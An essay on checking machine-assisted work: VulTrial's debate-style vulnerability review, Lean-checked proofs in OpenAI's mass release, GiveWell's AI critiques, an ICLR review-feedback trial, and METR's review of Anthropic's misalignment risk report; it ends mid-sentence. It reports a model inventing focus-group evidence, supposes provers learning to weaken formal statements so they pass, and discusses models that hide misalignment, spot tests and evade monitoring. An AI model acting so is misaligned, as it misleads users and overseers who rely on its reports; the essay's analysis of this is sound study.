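Longer trials produced a smaller share of correct pairs, which fell from 22.1% after one round of argument to 20.0% after two and 18.6% after three. In the first round, the code author accepted 1.7 charges for each one it refuted, and by the third it accepted three. The prosecutor also withdrew charges after the defender disputed them.

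*TitanCA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a later pipeline that uses VulTrial and has scanned code from more than 127,000 GitHub repositories. The pipeline first compares each function with known vulnerabilities and immediately flags any match. A trained model then screens the remaining functions and discards those it classifies as safe, and the rest go to VulTrial. The researchers originally ran VulTrial alongside the screening, but moved it after the screening because each trial takes several model calls.

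By March 2026, the pipeline had found 203 vulnerabilities that maintainers confirmed and fixed, 118 of which had CVE numbers. This is a much better record than the benchmark would suggest, but it is the result of the whole pipeline, not just the court. Some of the 203 may never have gone to trial, because findings that match a known flaw skip it. Zhang and colleagues also don't say how many of the pipeline's reports were wrong, so we can't tell how well the court filters them.

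### What the author can add

The model playing the code author in VulTrial hadn't written the code it defended. It saw the same function as the prosecutor, so it could offer a different reading of the code but no new facts. A real author may know things that aren't in the code under review, such as what the customer asked for, which cases the author deliberately ignored and what the rest of the system is supposed to guarantee.

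Suppose a reviewer finds that `late_fee` returns −6 for a book returned early, and the author replies that the library calls the function only for overdue books. The reviewer can't confirm this from the function alone, but can search for every place that calls it. If the author is right, the finding is minor. If the billing page calls it for all returned books, the reviewer has found both the bug and the mistaken assumption behind it, which may have caused other bugs.

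A model can answer a reviewer's questions about why it wrote something only if it still has a record of its work. In a new session, it has to infer a reason from the code, which the reviewer could do too. The reviewer should therefore question the model in the original session, or the model should write down its assumptions as it works.

The author's account can also mislead the reviewer, so the Claude Code team keeps the author's reasoning out of its first review. Song's rounds of questions added mostly false findings. It seems safer to review the artefact alone first, record the findings, and then ask the author only about facts that the code can't supply. The reviewer should check the replies against the code or a test, even when the author concedes the fault, because giving in when asked "Are you sure?" doesn't confirm that the fault exists.

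## Checking machine-written proofs: OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A mathematical proof covers every case, while a test run covers only the inputs that somebody tries. If the author writes the proof in a suitable programming language, a computer can check each step. Most mathematicians have instead written proofs in ordinary language and relied on other mathematicians to referee them.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A referee who spent a week on each paper would need almost 14 years to review them all.

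OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day. By 10 October another 14 had needed repairs, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calls normal for research at the frontier. These 17 papers make up 2.4% of the release, but they are only the ones in which somebody had found a problem within four days, so the share with errors is probably higher.

### One sign error and three withdrawals

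A sign error is a plus where there should be a minus, or the reverse. If `late_fee` subtracted the return date from the due date, it would pay late borrowers instead of charging them. In a proof, the seriousness of a sign error depends on how later steps use the result. Suppose two terms must cancel for a proof to work, and the author calculates 5 − 5 = 0. If the second term should have been positive, the total is 10, and every step that relied on the zero is no longer justified.

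OpenAI's sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others, so all three were withdrawn. One was about a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem about which features of a geometric shape come from polynomial equations.

The theorems in those papers may still be true, since an invalid method can give a correct result. For example, crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct. When a proof is withdrawn, its theorem is again neither proved nor disproved.

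Other papers in the release also depend on each other. One is about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, the question of whether an algorithm can always tell if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on new results from two other papers in the release. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with the papers that others build on.

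None of the three withdrawn papers came with code in Lean, the language OpenAI used for its computer-checked proofs, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the language. This is only slight evidence in Lean's favour, because about 55% of the papers had no Lean code and the withdrawals all came from one mistake, which could easily have fallen in that group by chance. How Lean works is a better reason to trust it.

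### Refereeing proofs in ordinary language

Papers without Lean code still need a referee. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

OpenAI had already found such proofs hard to judge. In February 2026 it published a model's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research problems written by leading experts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says it is hard to tell whether answers to these problems are correct without expert review. After hearing from experts, OpenAI thought at least five of the ten attempts were probably right, but it changed its mind about one it had been confident in (Digital Watch, *OpenAI model revises proof claim*).

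Language models can referee proofs too. In Tanveer's experiment with olympiad problems, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught more of the wrong solutions than gpt-oss-20b but also rejected far more of the right ones. Suppose both kept the same rates on 400 manuscripts, 20 of which had a serious error:

| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty manuscripts rejected | 17 | 11 |
| Sound manuscripts rejected | 132 | 7 |
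| Precision | 11% | 61% |

If Gemini were the referee, mathematicians would have to investigate 149 rejections to find 17 real errors. They would have much less to read with gpt-oss-20b but would miss nearly half of the errors. The estimate of seven false rejections for gpt-oss-20b is uncertain because it is scaled up from one false rejection among 52 correct solutions. That result is also consistent with a true rate of 10%, which would mean 38 false rejections.

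These are small models, and stronger ones would probably do better. The experiment also judged solutions by their answers. Since a solution can reach the right answer through a bad argument, some of the rejections counted as false may have been correct.

Research papers are much longer than olympiad solutions, which makes false alarms more likely. If a reviewer wrongly objects to a sound step with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, then over n steps

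chance of at least one false objection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 0.1%, a reviewer will raise a false objection to a 20-step solution about 2% of the time and to a 1,000-step paper 63% of the time. Although the reviewer is just as careful in both cases, a verdict on the whole paper is far less useful than a verdict on each step. An author can try to answer a false objection by writing out the disputed step in Lean.

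### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians constantly use results they haven't checked themselves. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck" and describes how Lean, introduced in 2013, reduces the need for repeated manual checking.

The library's rule for late fees takes only a few lines in Lean, with dates written as day numbers:

```lean
def lateFee (due returned : Int) : Int :=
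  2 * (returned - due)

theorem fee_not_negative (due returned : Int)
    (not_early : due ≤ returned) :
    0 ≤ lateFee due returned := by
  unfold lateFee
  omega
```

The first two lines define the fee. `Int` means a whole number, which can be negative. The theorem is that if the borrower doesn't return the book early, the fee is at least zero. The proof comes after `by`. `unfold` replaces `lateFee` with its definition, and `omega` is a program that looks for proofs about whole numbers.

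Nobody has to trust `omega`, because it produces a detailed proof for the kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, to check. In *Lean*, notes from an MIT lecture, Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain that this design suits AI because the kernel can check proofs from untrusted sources. The kernel applies the same rules whatever method a model used to write the proof.

Without the `not_early` condition, the proof fails, and no other proof could succeed, because a book returned three days early gives −6. With the condition, the theorem covers every possible pair of dates, which no number of test runs could do.

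Lean also lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing step and continue with the rest. A file that still contains `sorry` has an incomplete proof. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier release of ten proofs, in August, contained no `sorry`. An author can also declare an unproved claim as an axiom and use it in a proof. A reader can easily catch this because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem uses.

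The kernel itself can have bugs. Xena mentions a past soundness bug, the kind that could let Lean accept a proof of something false. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, notes in *Lean* that users can export proofs and check them independently. A second checker helps as a second reviewer does, provided its programmers haven't made the same mistake.

Lean's rejections are harder to interpret than its acceptances. Written proofs skip steps that specialists consider obvious, and Lean rejects a proof until somebody fills them in. A failed attempt may therefore mean that the theorem is false, that the argument has a gap, or only that nobody has finished translating the proof into Lean.

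Translating proofs into Lean is getting easier. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes using AI to verify research papers in Lean and gives instructions for any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model. A referee who doubts a long argument could reasonably ask the author to try this first.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks the formal statement, which may differ from what the paper claims. Lean's `Nat` type contains only whole numbers from zero upwards, so 2 − 5 is defined as 0 in that type. If a programmer changes every `Int` in the example to `Nat` and deletes the `not_early` condition, Lean accepts the proof that the fee is never negative, even though the Python function still returns −6.

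Xena gives a similar example with Fermat's Last Theorem, under which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A two-line version in Lean looks right but uses `Nat`, which includes zero. Setting a, b and c to 0 and n to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the formal statement is false.

That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove the false version. The dangerous mistakes make a theorem easier to prove, as `Nat` did with the late fee. A model trained to produce proofs that Lean accepts might learn to make such mistakes, much as a model trained against a code reviewer might learn to satisfy the reviewer.

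In OpenAI's release, the formal statement was sometimes openly about a smaller result than the paper's main one. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, an intermediate result. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean" could easily assume it did.

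This also helps explain why reports differ on how much of the release Lean had checked. Xena's figure, around 45% of the 722 papers (about 325), includes any paper with some Lean code. Leech and colleagues count headline results with a complete certificate and give 42%, which would be about 156 out of 372 problems. The two figures are compatible because a single problem can have several papers, and OpenAI said it would add more Lean proofs after the release. Neither figure measures the share of papers whose main claim somebody has matched to its formal statement.

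Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that many of the papers still hadn't had all the necessary checks, although its author had no reason to expect the papers to fail them.

The question came up again in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and the papers also state that infinitely many exist. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which settles the conjecture, but the claim that infinitely many exist needs its own check.

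Comparing a formal statement with the claim it represents can take minutes or months. One of the October papers spends 199 pages proving that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully. Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging there. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, without any proof, needed more than 10,000 additional lines because Mathlib didn't yet contain the necessary definitions.

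### Axiom's proof of the classification

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, roughly as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The classification theorem says that each finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean-checked version that AI agents had written in 24 days.

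The agents exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments. This reflects rather well on the human referees, who missed these errors but accepted a theorem that turned out to be right. OpenAI's release shows a similar pattern so far, with 14 papers repaired and only one known error serious enough to cause withdrawals.

The classification is a favourable case, though, because it received far more scrutiny than an ordinary paper with two referees and a handful of readers. Specialists spent decades rereading and simplifying it because so much else depended on it. Even so, they had declared it complete in the early 1980s while the part on "quasithin" groups rested on an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published the missing proof only in 2004.

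Axiom's proof replaces most of that reading with the smaller job of checking the formal statement and its definitions, which nobody seems to have finished. The file with the statement draws on over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully, and thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

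That is good evidence against one kind of mistake. If the code defined the largest sporadic group, the Monster, incorrectly, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The formal theorem would then be false, and no proof could pass. If a definition instead let in extra groups, the theorem would still be true but weaker than the one mathematicians wanted. A definition that covered every group would make the theorem trivial.

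A mistaken definition in a shared library can also affect every later proof that uses it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI and support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but they warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

### What a reader still has to check

A sceptical reader should first run the code. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Xena's author to look at the 13 million lines. The author put the code in a sandbox in case it deleted files, but soon ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the author declined to make any claim about the result until the code compiled there. Few referees have such a machine, so most readers will have to rely on someone else's run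 for the biggest proofs.

The reader can then test the formal statement as a code reviewer would test a function, by trying edge cases. Trying zeros is enough to show that the two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem is wrong. For a long definition, the reader can ask for proofs of facts that experts already know. For example, the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so a definition that gives it any other number is wrong. Passing a few such tests doesn't prove that a definition is right, but running them is much quicker than reading thousands of lines and catches different mistakes.

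It also helps if the model that writes the proof doesn't write the statement. If a model misreads a problem, the same mistake may appear in both the paper and the Lean code, and the two will then agree. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures repository, where someone proposed the 10,000-line version of the Hodge conjecture, lets people write and debate statements before a proof exists, so a prover has to prove a statement that somebody else wrote.

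Even when the statement is right, Lean has checked only the formal proof. The paper may explain the argument badly, skip a step that is in the code, or contain an error that isn't in the code. Such flaws don't matter to someone who only wants to use the theorem, but anyone who wants to adapt the method has to read the paper, and a referee also has to judge whether it credits earlier work. OpenAI has promised better citations and clearer exposition in future releases.

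## Red-team critique of research at GiveWell

GiveWell, an American non-profit, recommends grants, mostly for health programmes in poor countries, based on evidence reviews. Its researchers combine published trials, data from charities and their own judgement in spreadsheets that estimate how much good a programme does per dollar. Unlike a step in a mathematical proof, an estimate of how many deaths a bed net prevents cannot be checked in Lean. In 2025 the researchers asked language models to find weaknesses in these analyses, so in this case a machine reviewed people's work.

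GiveWell already had reason to think red-team critique was worthwhile. In 2023 its staff challenged their own research on four top charities and found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* roughly estimates that the exercise led to about $37 million in grants the following year that GiveWell wouldn't otherwise have made, and prevented about $20 million in grants that it would have. Grants that year totalled about $340 million. But GiveWell didn't have enough staff to examine every programme this thoroughly.

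### How the models reviewed the research

At first, staff simply gave a model a published report and asked for critiques. Many of the critiques repeated concerns that the report already discussed, made academic points that wouldn't change the estimate, or exaggerated speculative problems. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes the procedure that replaced this:

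1. ChatGPT 5 Pro searched the academic literature on a programme and wrote a summary of 15 to 20 pages.
2. A second model received the summary, GiveWell's report and internal documents such as transcripts of calls with experts. It had to list 20 to 30 possible critiques, check whether the report already covered each one, judge how much each could change the programme's cost-effectiveness, and keep the best 15.
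3. Researchers who worked on the programme read the critiques and chose the ones worth investigating.

The prompt also listed categories to cover, such as evidence quality and implementation problems. It included questions meant to produce less obvious ideas, such as how someone from the target community would explain why the programme won't work.

In a forum post, GiveWell says it found this prompt by trial and error and doesn't know which parts of it help. Checking for novelty reduced repeated critiques but didn't eliminate them. Asking for many citations at the start made the critiques worse, so researchers waited until a critique seemed credible and then asked for its sources in the same chat.

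Staff tried the procedure on six areas. The last column counts critiques that GiveWell had not considered before.

| Area | Critiques | Worth investigating | New to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment in pregnancy | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
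| Seasonal malaria medicine for children | three sets | 3 | 0 |
| Insecticide-treated bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |

Excluding the seasonal medicine, for which staff ran three versions of the procedure, 14 of about 85 critiques (16%) were worth investigating. That fits GiveWell's estimate that about 85% were not useful. Only six of the roughly 85 (7%) were both useful and new.

Some of the useful critiques raised problems that staff had already identified but hadn't included in the documents they gave the model. Brendan Phillips adds that these problems weren't in GiveWell's public writing on those topics either. The model had therefore found some real concerns without copying them from GiveWell. This is a little like planting known faults, except that GiveWell counted only the concerns the model found, not the ones it missed, so we can't calculate recall.

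### Regression to the mean and an invented focus group

One of the new critiques concerned children treated for acute malnutrition. GiveWell's estimate relied on measurements taken when children entered and left a programme. A child's measured weight varies with hydration, time of day and measurement error. Suppose a child's weight averages 8 kilograms, and a programme admits the child on a day when the scale reads 7.8. The next reading will probably be closer to 8, so a before-and-after comparison could make the programme appear to have added 0.2 kilograms even if the treatment did nothing.

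Statisticians call this regression to the mean. GiveWell agreed that it probably inflates the estimate, although the estimate also leaves out some of the programmes' benefits, such as antibiotics and medical referrals. GiveWell began looking for other ways to model the treatment's effect.

The chlorination review included a much worse critique. The model wrote that the free chlorine dispensers GiveWell funds might make local officials less willing to invest in piped water, and it cited 2024 focus groups in Kenya and Malawi as evidence. When staff asked about the focus groups, the model couldn't substantiate the claim, and a quick literature search found no record of them.

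GiveWell kept the critique anyway. If the dispensers delayed piped water by even two years, the loss could be substantial, so staff planned to ask local officials and experts about it. Developers would normally dismiss a code review comment that cited a nonexistent line, but this concern was plausible without the citation. The invented evidence still did harm because it made a guess look like a finding, and someone had to spend time discovering the error.

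Other citations in the AI's critique were real. One criticism was that few male partners of women with syphilis get treated, and an untreated partner can reinfect the woman. The critique cited studies in which fewer than 20% of partners attended, and GiveWell found a Ugandan study in which 18.3% received treatment. GiveWell's model already assumed that 32% of treated women would be reinfected before their next birth, but staff concluded that they might be underestimating the problem.

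### What the models couldn't do

The models filtered their own critiques poorly, even though the prompt told them to select the best. They often criticised data or methods that GiveWell didn't use. They also gave numerical estimates with no solid basis, such as a 15% to 25% reduction in cost-effectiveness. The prompt had asked them to state the size of each effect, but they couldn't work properly with the spreadsheets needed to calculate it. Phillips says the most complex spreadsheets have more than 1,500 lines and ten tabs.

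The models helped most when there was a lot of published research that GiveWell hadn't read. Phillips compares this to having a "SuperGoogle" that researches a topic and then looks for differences between the literature and GiveWell's report. This worked well for syphilis, but less well for bed nets, which GiveWell had studied for years, and for malaria vaccines, which were too new to have much literature.

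By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that newer models had raised the share of useful critiques to about 30%, which wasn't enough to change how its researchers worked. It later built a system of several agents, most of them playing different critics, and Phillips reports that this system performs better than the original procedure. But in a podcast recorded in August 2026, GiveWell still described "more limited success" with AI critiques of its research than with a tool that looks for errors in its cost-effectiveness models. With human oversight, that tool catches mistakes that staff used to find by tedious checking.

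The difference makes sense, because a wrong spreadsheet formula is much like a bug in a program. Anyone who doubts the finding can recalculate the cell.

An outside developer also tried several agents on GiveWell's chlorination research. *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* reports that 28 of 31 critiques, about 90%, passed a verifier and an adversarial review. This isn't comparable with GiveWell's 15%, because models judged these critiques and GiveWell's researchers judged the earlier ones. The developer acknowledges that the filters may have been too permissive. The rerun also used Claude, while GiveWell had preferred ChatGPT, so part of any improvement could come from the model.

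### Deciding whether a critique was useful

A programmer and a reviewer who disagree about `late_fee` can run it, but GiveWell's staff could not test whether chlorine dispensers discourage investment in pipes, at least not in the hour they spent on each set of critiques. The staff's opinion was the only measure of the critiques' quality, and they were judging criticism of their own work.

GiveWell staff may have dismissed some true critiques. For example, they set aside some critiques of the malaria vaccine research as overstated relative to expert consensus. That rule is sensible, but if the consensus is wrong, it counts correct challenges to it as useless. Staff may also have accepted critiques that were plausible but false. They kept the concern about piped water even though the evidence for it did not hold up, and it may or may not turn out to be true.

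The 15% doesn't measure precision either. GiveWell counted a critique as not useful if it misunderstood the research or was unlikely to affect the bottom line, and a critique of the second kind can still be correct. Precision could therefore be well above 15%, or below it if many of the concerns that staff chose to investigate turn out to be unfounded.

Each report took about 75 minutes of staff time, 15 to run the prompts and an hour to read the results. Excluding the report on the seasonal medicine, that comes to about 27 minutes for each critique worth investigating and about an hour for each new one, not counting the time to investigate them. A commenter on GiveWell's post asked what researchers would have found by spending the same time reading the literature. Phillips replied that GiveWell hadn't rigorously compared the two, but thought the models were worth using on syphilis and family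 planning and not on bed nets or vaccinations.

GiveWell could instead count the grants that changed, as it did after its human red-team exercise in 2023. This measures importance better than a researcher's first impression, but it takes a year or more, and a changed decision isn't necessarily a better one. A quicker improvement would be to have researchers from another team judge the critiques without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them.

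### The feedback trial at ICLR 2025

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, ran a much larger, randomised trial of how reviewers respond when a model criticises their reviews. The trial took place at ICLR, a major AI conference where researchers review one another's papers. They randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. In code-review terms, people were the reviewers and the model was the critic.

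An hour after a reviewer submitted an eligible review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 read the review and the paper. Two copies of the model drafted comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty ones, and a fifth formatted the rest. The comments were requests to make vague criticisms specific, pointers to parts of the paper that might answer the reviewer's questions, or notes about unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the conference's organisers could see them, and the reviewer could ignore them.

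Reviewers revised 5,031 (26.6%) of the 18,946 reviews on which the system posted feedback, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. This comparison slightly exaggerates the effect by leaving out 3,521 eligible reviews that got no feedback, mostly because the system classified them as not needing any. Even if reviewers revised none of those, the revision rate among all eligible reviews would still be 22%, 13 points above the control group.

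The feedback clearly led people to revise, but the evidence that it improved their reviews is weaker. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues drew those pairs from reviews where the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. The revised reviews were also longer, by an average of 80 words across all revisions, and Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judging peer reviews were strongly biased by length.

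The trial didn't test whether the reviewers' criticisms were correct. The system had to quote the paper before telling a reviewer that they had misunderstood it, so it rarely made such comments, and nearly all of its feedback was about vagueness. A reviewer who wrongly thinks that a proof fails can act on that feedback by explaining the mistaken objection in more detail, which makes it easier for authors to answer but no more correct.

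One of the few corrections had a mixed result. A reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed out that the paper seemed to include results for Llama 2, and the reviewer then asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset instead.

Papers with at least one eligible review were accepted 32.3% of the time, compared with 30.8% for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Even a significant difference wouldn't have shown that the decisions were more accurate, since nobody had an independent measure of which papers deserved acceptance.

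### Finding known errors in published papers

Researchers can measure correctness if they already know where a paper's errors are. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used 26 mathematics and computer science papers containing 29 errors in equations or proofs, all serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55%) in a single reading. Google's tool, which divides a paper into sections and spends more computing on the difficult ones, found 26 (90%).

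In one paper, the single reading accepted a false claim on which the main theorem depended, while the tool constructed a counterexample. The test used real errors that human referees had missed, so it is more realistic than one with planted errors. But it is small, and Google was testing its own product. The corrections were already public, so the models could have come across some of them. The test measured only recall and did not count false alarms.

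A survey of authors who used an earlier version of the tool gives some idea of how common false alarms are. Among 124 authors at a theory conference, 93% called the feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 56% said it was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Among 733 at a machine-learning conference, the figures were 91% and 65%. Many authors evidently found feedback helpful even when much of it was wrong, so GiveWell's measure of usefulness would be a poor guide to accuracy here.

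False alarms vary greatly with the model and the task. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three open-weight models reported "clear errors" in most of the published articles they read, but a spot check found that some were wrong and others trivial. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts checked 316 mistakes that an AI checker reported in published AI papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. That checker looked for objective mistakes, and most of those it found were minor. GiveWell was asking for weaknesses that could change a grant, which are harder to find.

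The tests closest to GiveWell's work use studies of people. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested models on papers that evaluate public policies. Early reasoning models found about 30% of the errors, and by July 2026 the best model found 99% in the part of the test with single errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with a different model, so there is no matching false-alarm rate for the 99% result.

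Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting part of it. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 but made 512 comments. Nobody checked whether the other comments were correct, though some probably were, since the original papers had their own flaws. Planted errors can also be doubtful. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) audited 40 errors it had inserted into papers and judged only 33 clearly valid.

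Litvak's systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, and all seven they missed were deletions. One of them removed a paper's statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that the researchers reported only the results that worked. GiveWell's prompt included a request for overlooked factors, which might have helped, but Litvak didn't test a prompt like that.

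## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

GiveWell can ask local officials whether chlorine dispensers delay piped water. An argument that an AI model won't cause a catastrophe is harder to check, and waiting to see what happens doesn't help much. Even if the risk were 5% a year, a year without a catastrophe would be 95% likely.

Anthropic published an argument of this kind in August 2026, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of it in October. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the argument had serious weaknesses.

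### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models as of 15 July 2026. It is 186 pages long and addresses three threats, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. METR's October review concerns one of them, misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The misalignment part of Anthropic's report centres on Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk low, up from "very low" in February, but thought the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating.

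The argument has eight main claims:

1. The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. Severe unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain contexts should do little harm.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
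6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from the kind in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has considered the possible threats well enough.
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody built in deliberately is low.

A catastrophe of this sort requires a misaligned model, the ability to do enormous harm, and safeguards that fail. Claim 1 is about ability, claims 5 and 6 are about safeguards, and most of the rest are about misalignment. Claim 3 matters a great deal because Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards against general, unnoticed misalignment than against the other kinds. If claim 3 is wrong, those safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to work.

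Anthropic supports claim 3 with four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Anthropic's judgement of hidden, general misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with its earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The way it trained these particular models | Somewhat unlikely |
| Its alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

None of these judgements is as strong as the "very unlikely" in the claim. Several pieces of modest evidence can still justify a strong claim if they are independent. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment starts at 50%, and each piece of evidence alone would reduce it to 25%, changing the odds from 1:1 to 1:3. Four independent pieces would change the odds to 1:81, or about 1.2%. If all four depend on the same mistaken assumption, together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one alone.

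Several of them might share the assumption that a misaligned model would reveal its misalignment when people examined it. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It lists three other limitations: the models may be better at acting covertly than it thinks, their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, and context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

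### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. The reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight".

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Its reviewers gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

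In terms of the eight claims, METR accepted something close to claim 1, doubted that Anthropic had established claim 3, and had less faith in the monitoring behind claims 5 and 6. It could still accept the conclusion because a catastrophe requires all three conditions. A simple model, with invented numbers, multiplies their probabilities:

| | Developer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The model is misaligned | 2% | 20% |
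| If so, it can cause a catastrophe | 1% | 1% |
| If so, safeguards fail | 30% | 80% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 0.006% | 0.16% |
| Risk if the second row rises to 50% | 0.3% | 8% |

Anthropic and METR could both call the risk low today, even though METR's estimate is about 27 times higher. Once the models become more capable, METR's estimate rises to 8%, which few people would call low. A developer that noted METR's agreement but ignored its objections would be badly prepared for that change.

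METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's arguments in its review of a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, accepting the conclusion but calling several of the supporting claims weak. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was harsher. It concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's February 2026 claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research.

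In November, METR reviewed the August version of that argument. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is more useful than a general complaint about the evidence, because a threshold is supposed to affect what a company does next.

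Anthropic commented on the October review before it came out. In response, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes, mostly to wording, and kept all their conclusions. Anthropic had replied publicly to reviews of its 2025 pilot report. The company largely agreed with the reviewers in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* but did not endorse every concern.

### Looking for defeaters

Engineers who build aircraft, railways and nuclear plants often have to write a similar argument, called a safety case or assurance case. It states a claim about a system, breaks that claim into smaller ones and supports those with evidence. The danger is that people who already believe the system is safe will collect evidence that agrees with them.

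In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", partly because the type had flown for 30 years.

Eliminative argumentation is meant to counter this by starting with reasons for doubt. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed it at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The reviewer lists defeaters, which are reasons that part of the argument could fail, and the author has to answer each one with evidence or leave it unresolved. A defeater can be a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the step from the evidence to the claim.

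Suppose the claim is that a library's `late_fee` function never returns a negative number, and the evidence is that it passed 400 tests. A reviewer could attack the claim by running the function on a book returned early and getting −6. The reviewer could attack the evidence by showing that nobody ran the tests. Or the reviewer could accept that the function passed every test but point out that all 400 used overdue books, so the results don't support the claim.

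The same method works on Anthropic's alignment assessment. The argument is roughly that the assessment found no severe, general misalignment in the models, so such misalignment is unlikely. A reviewer might list three defeaters:

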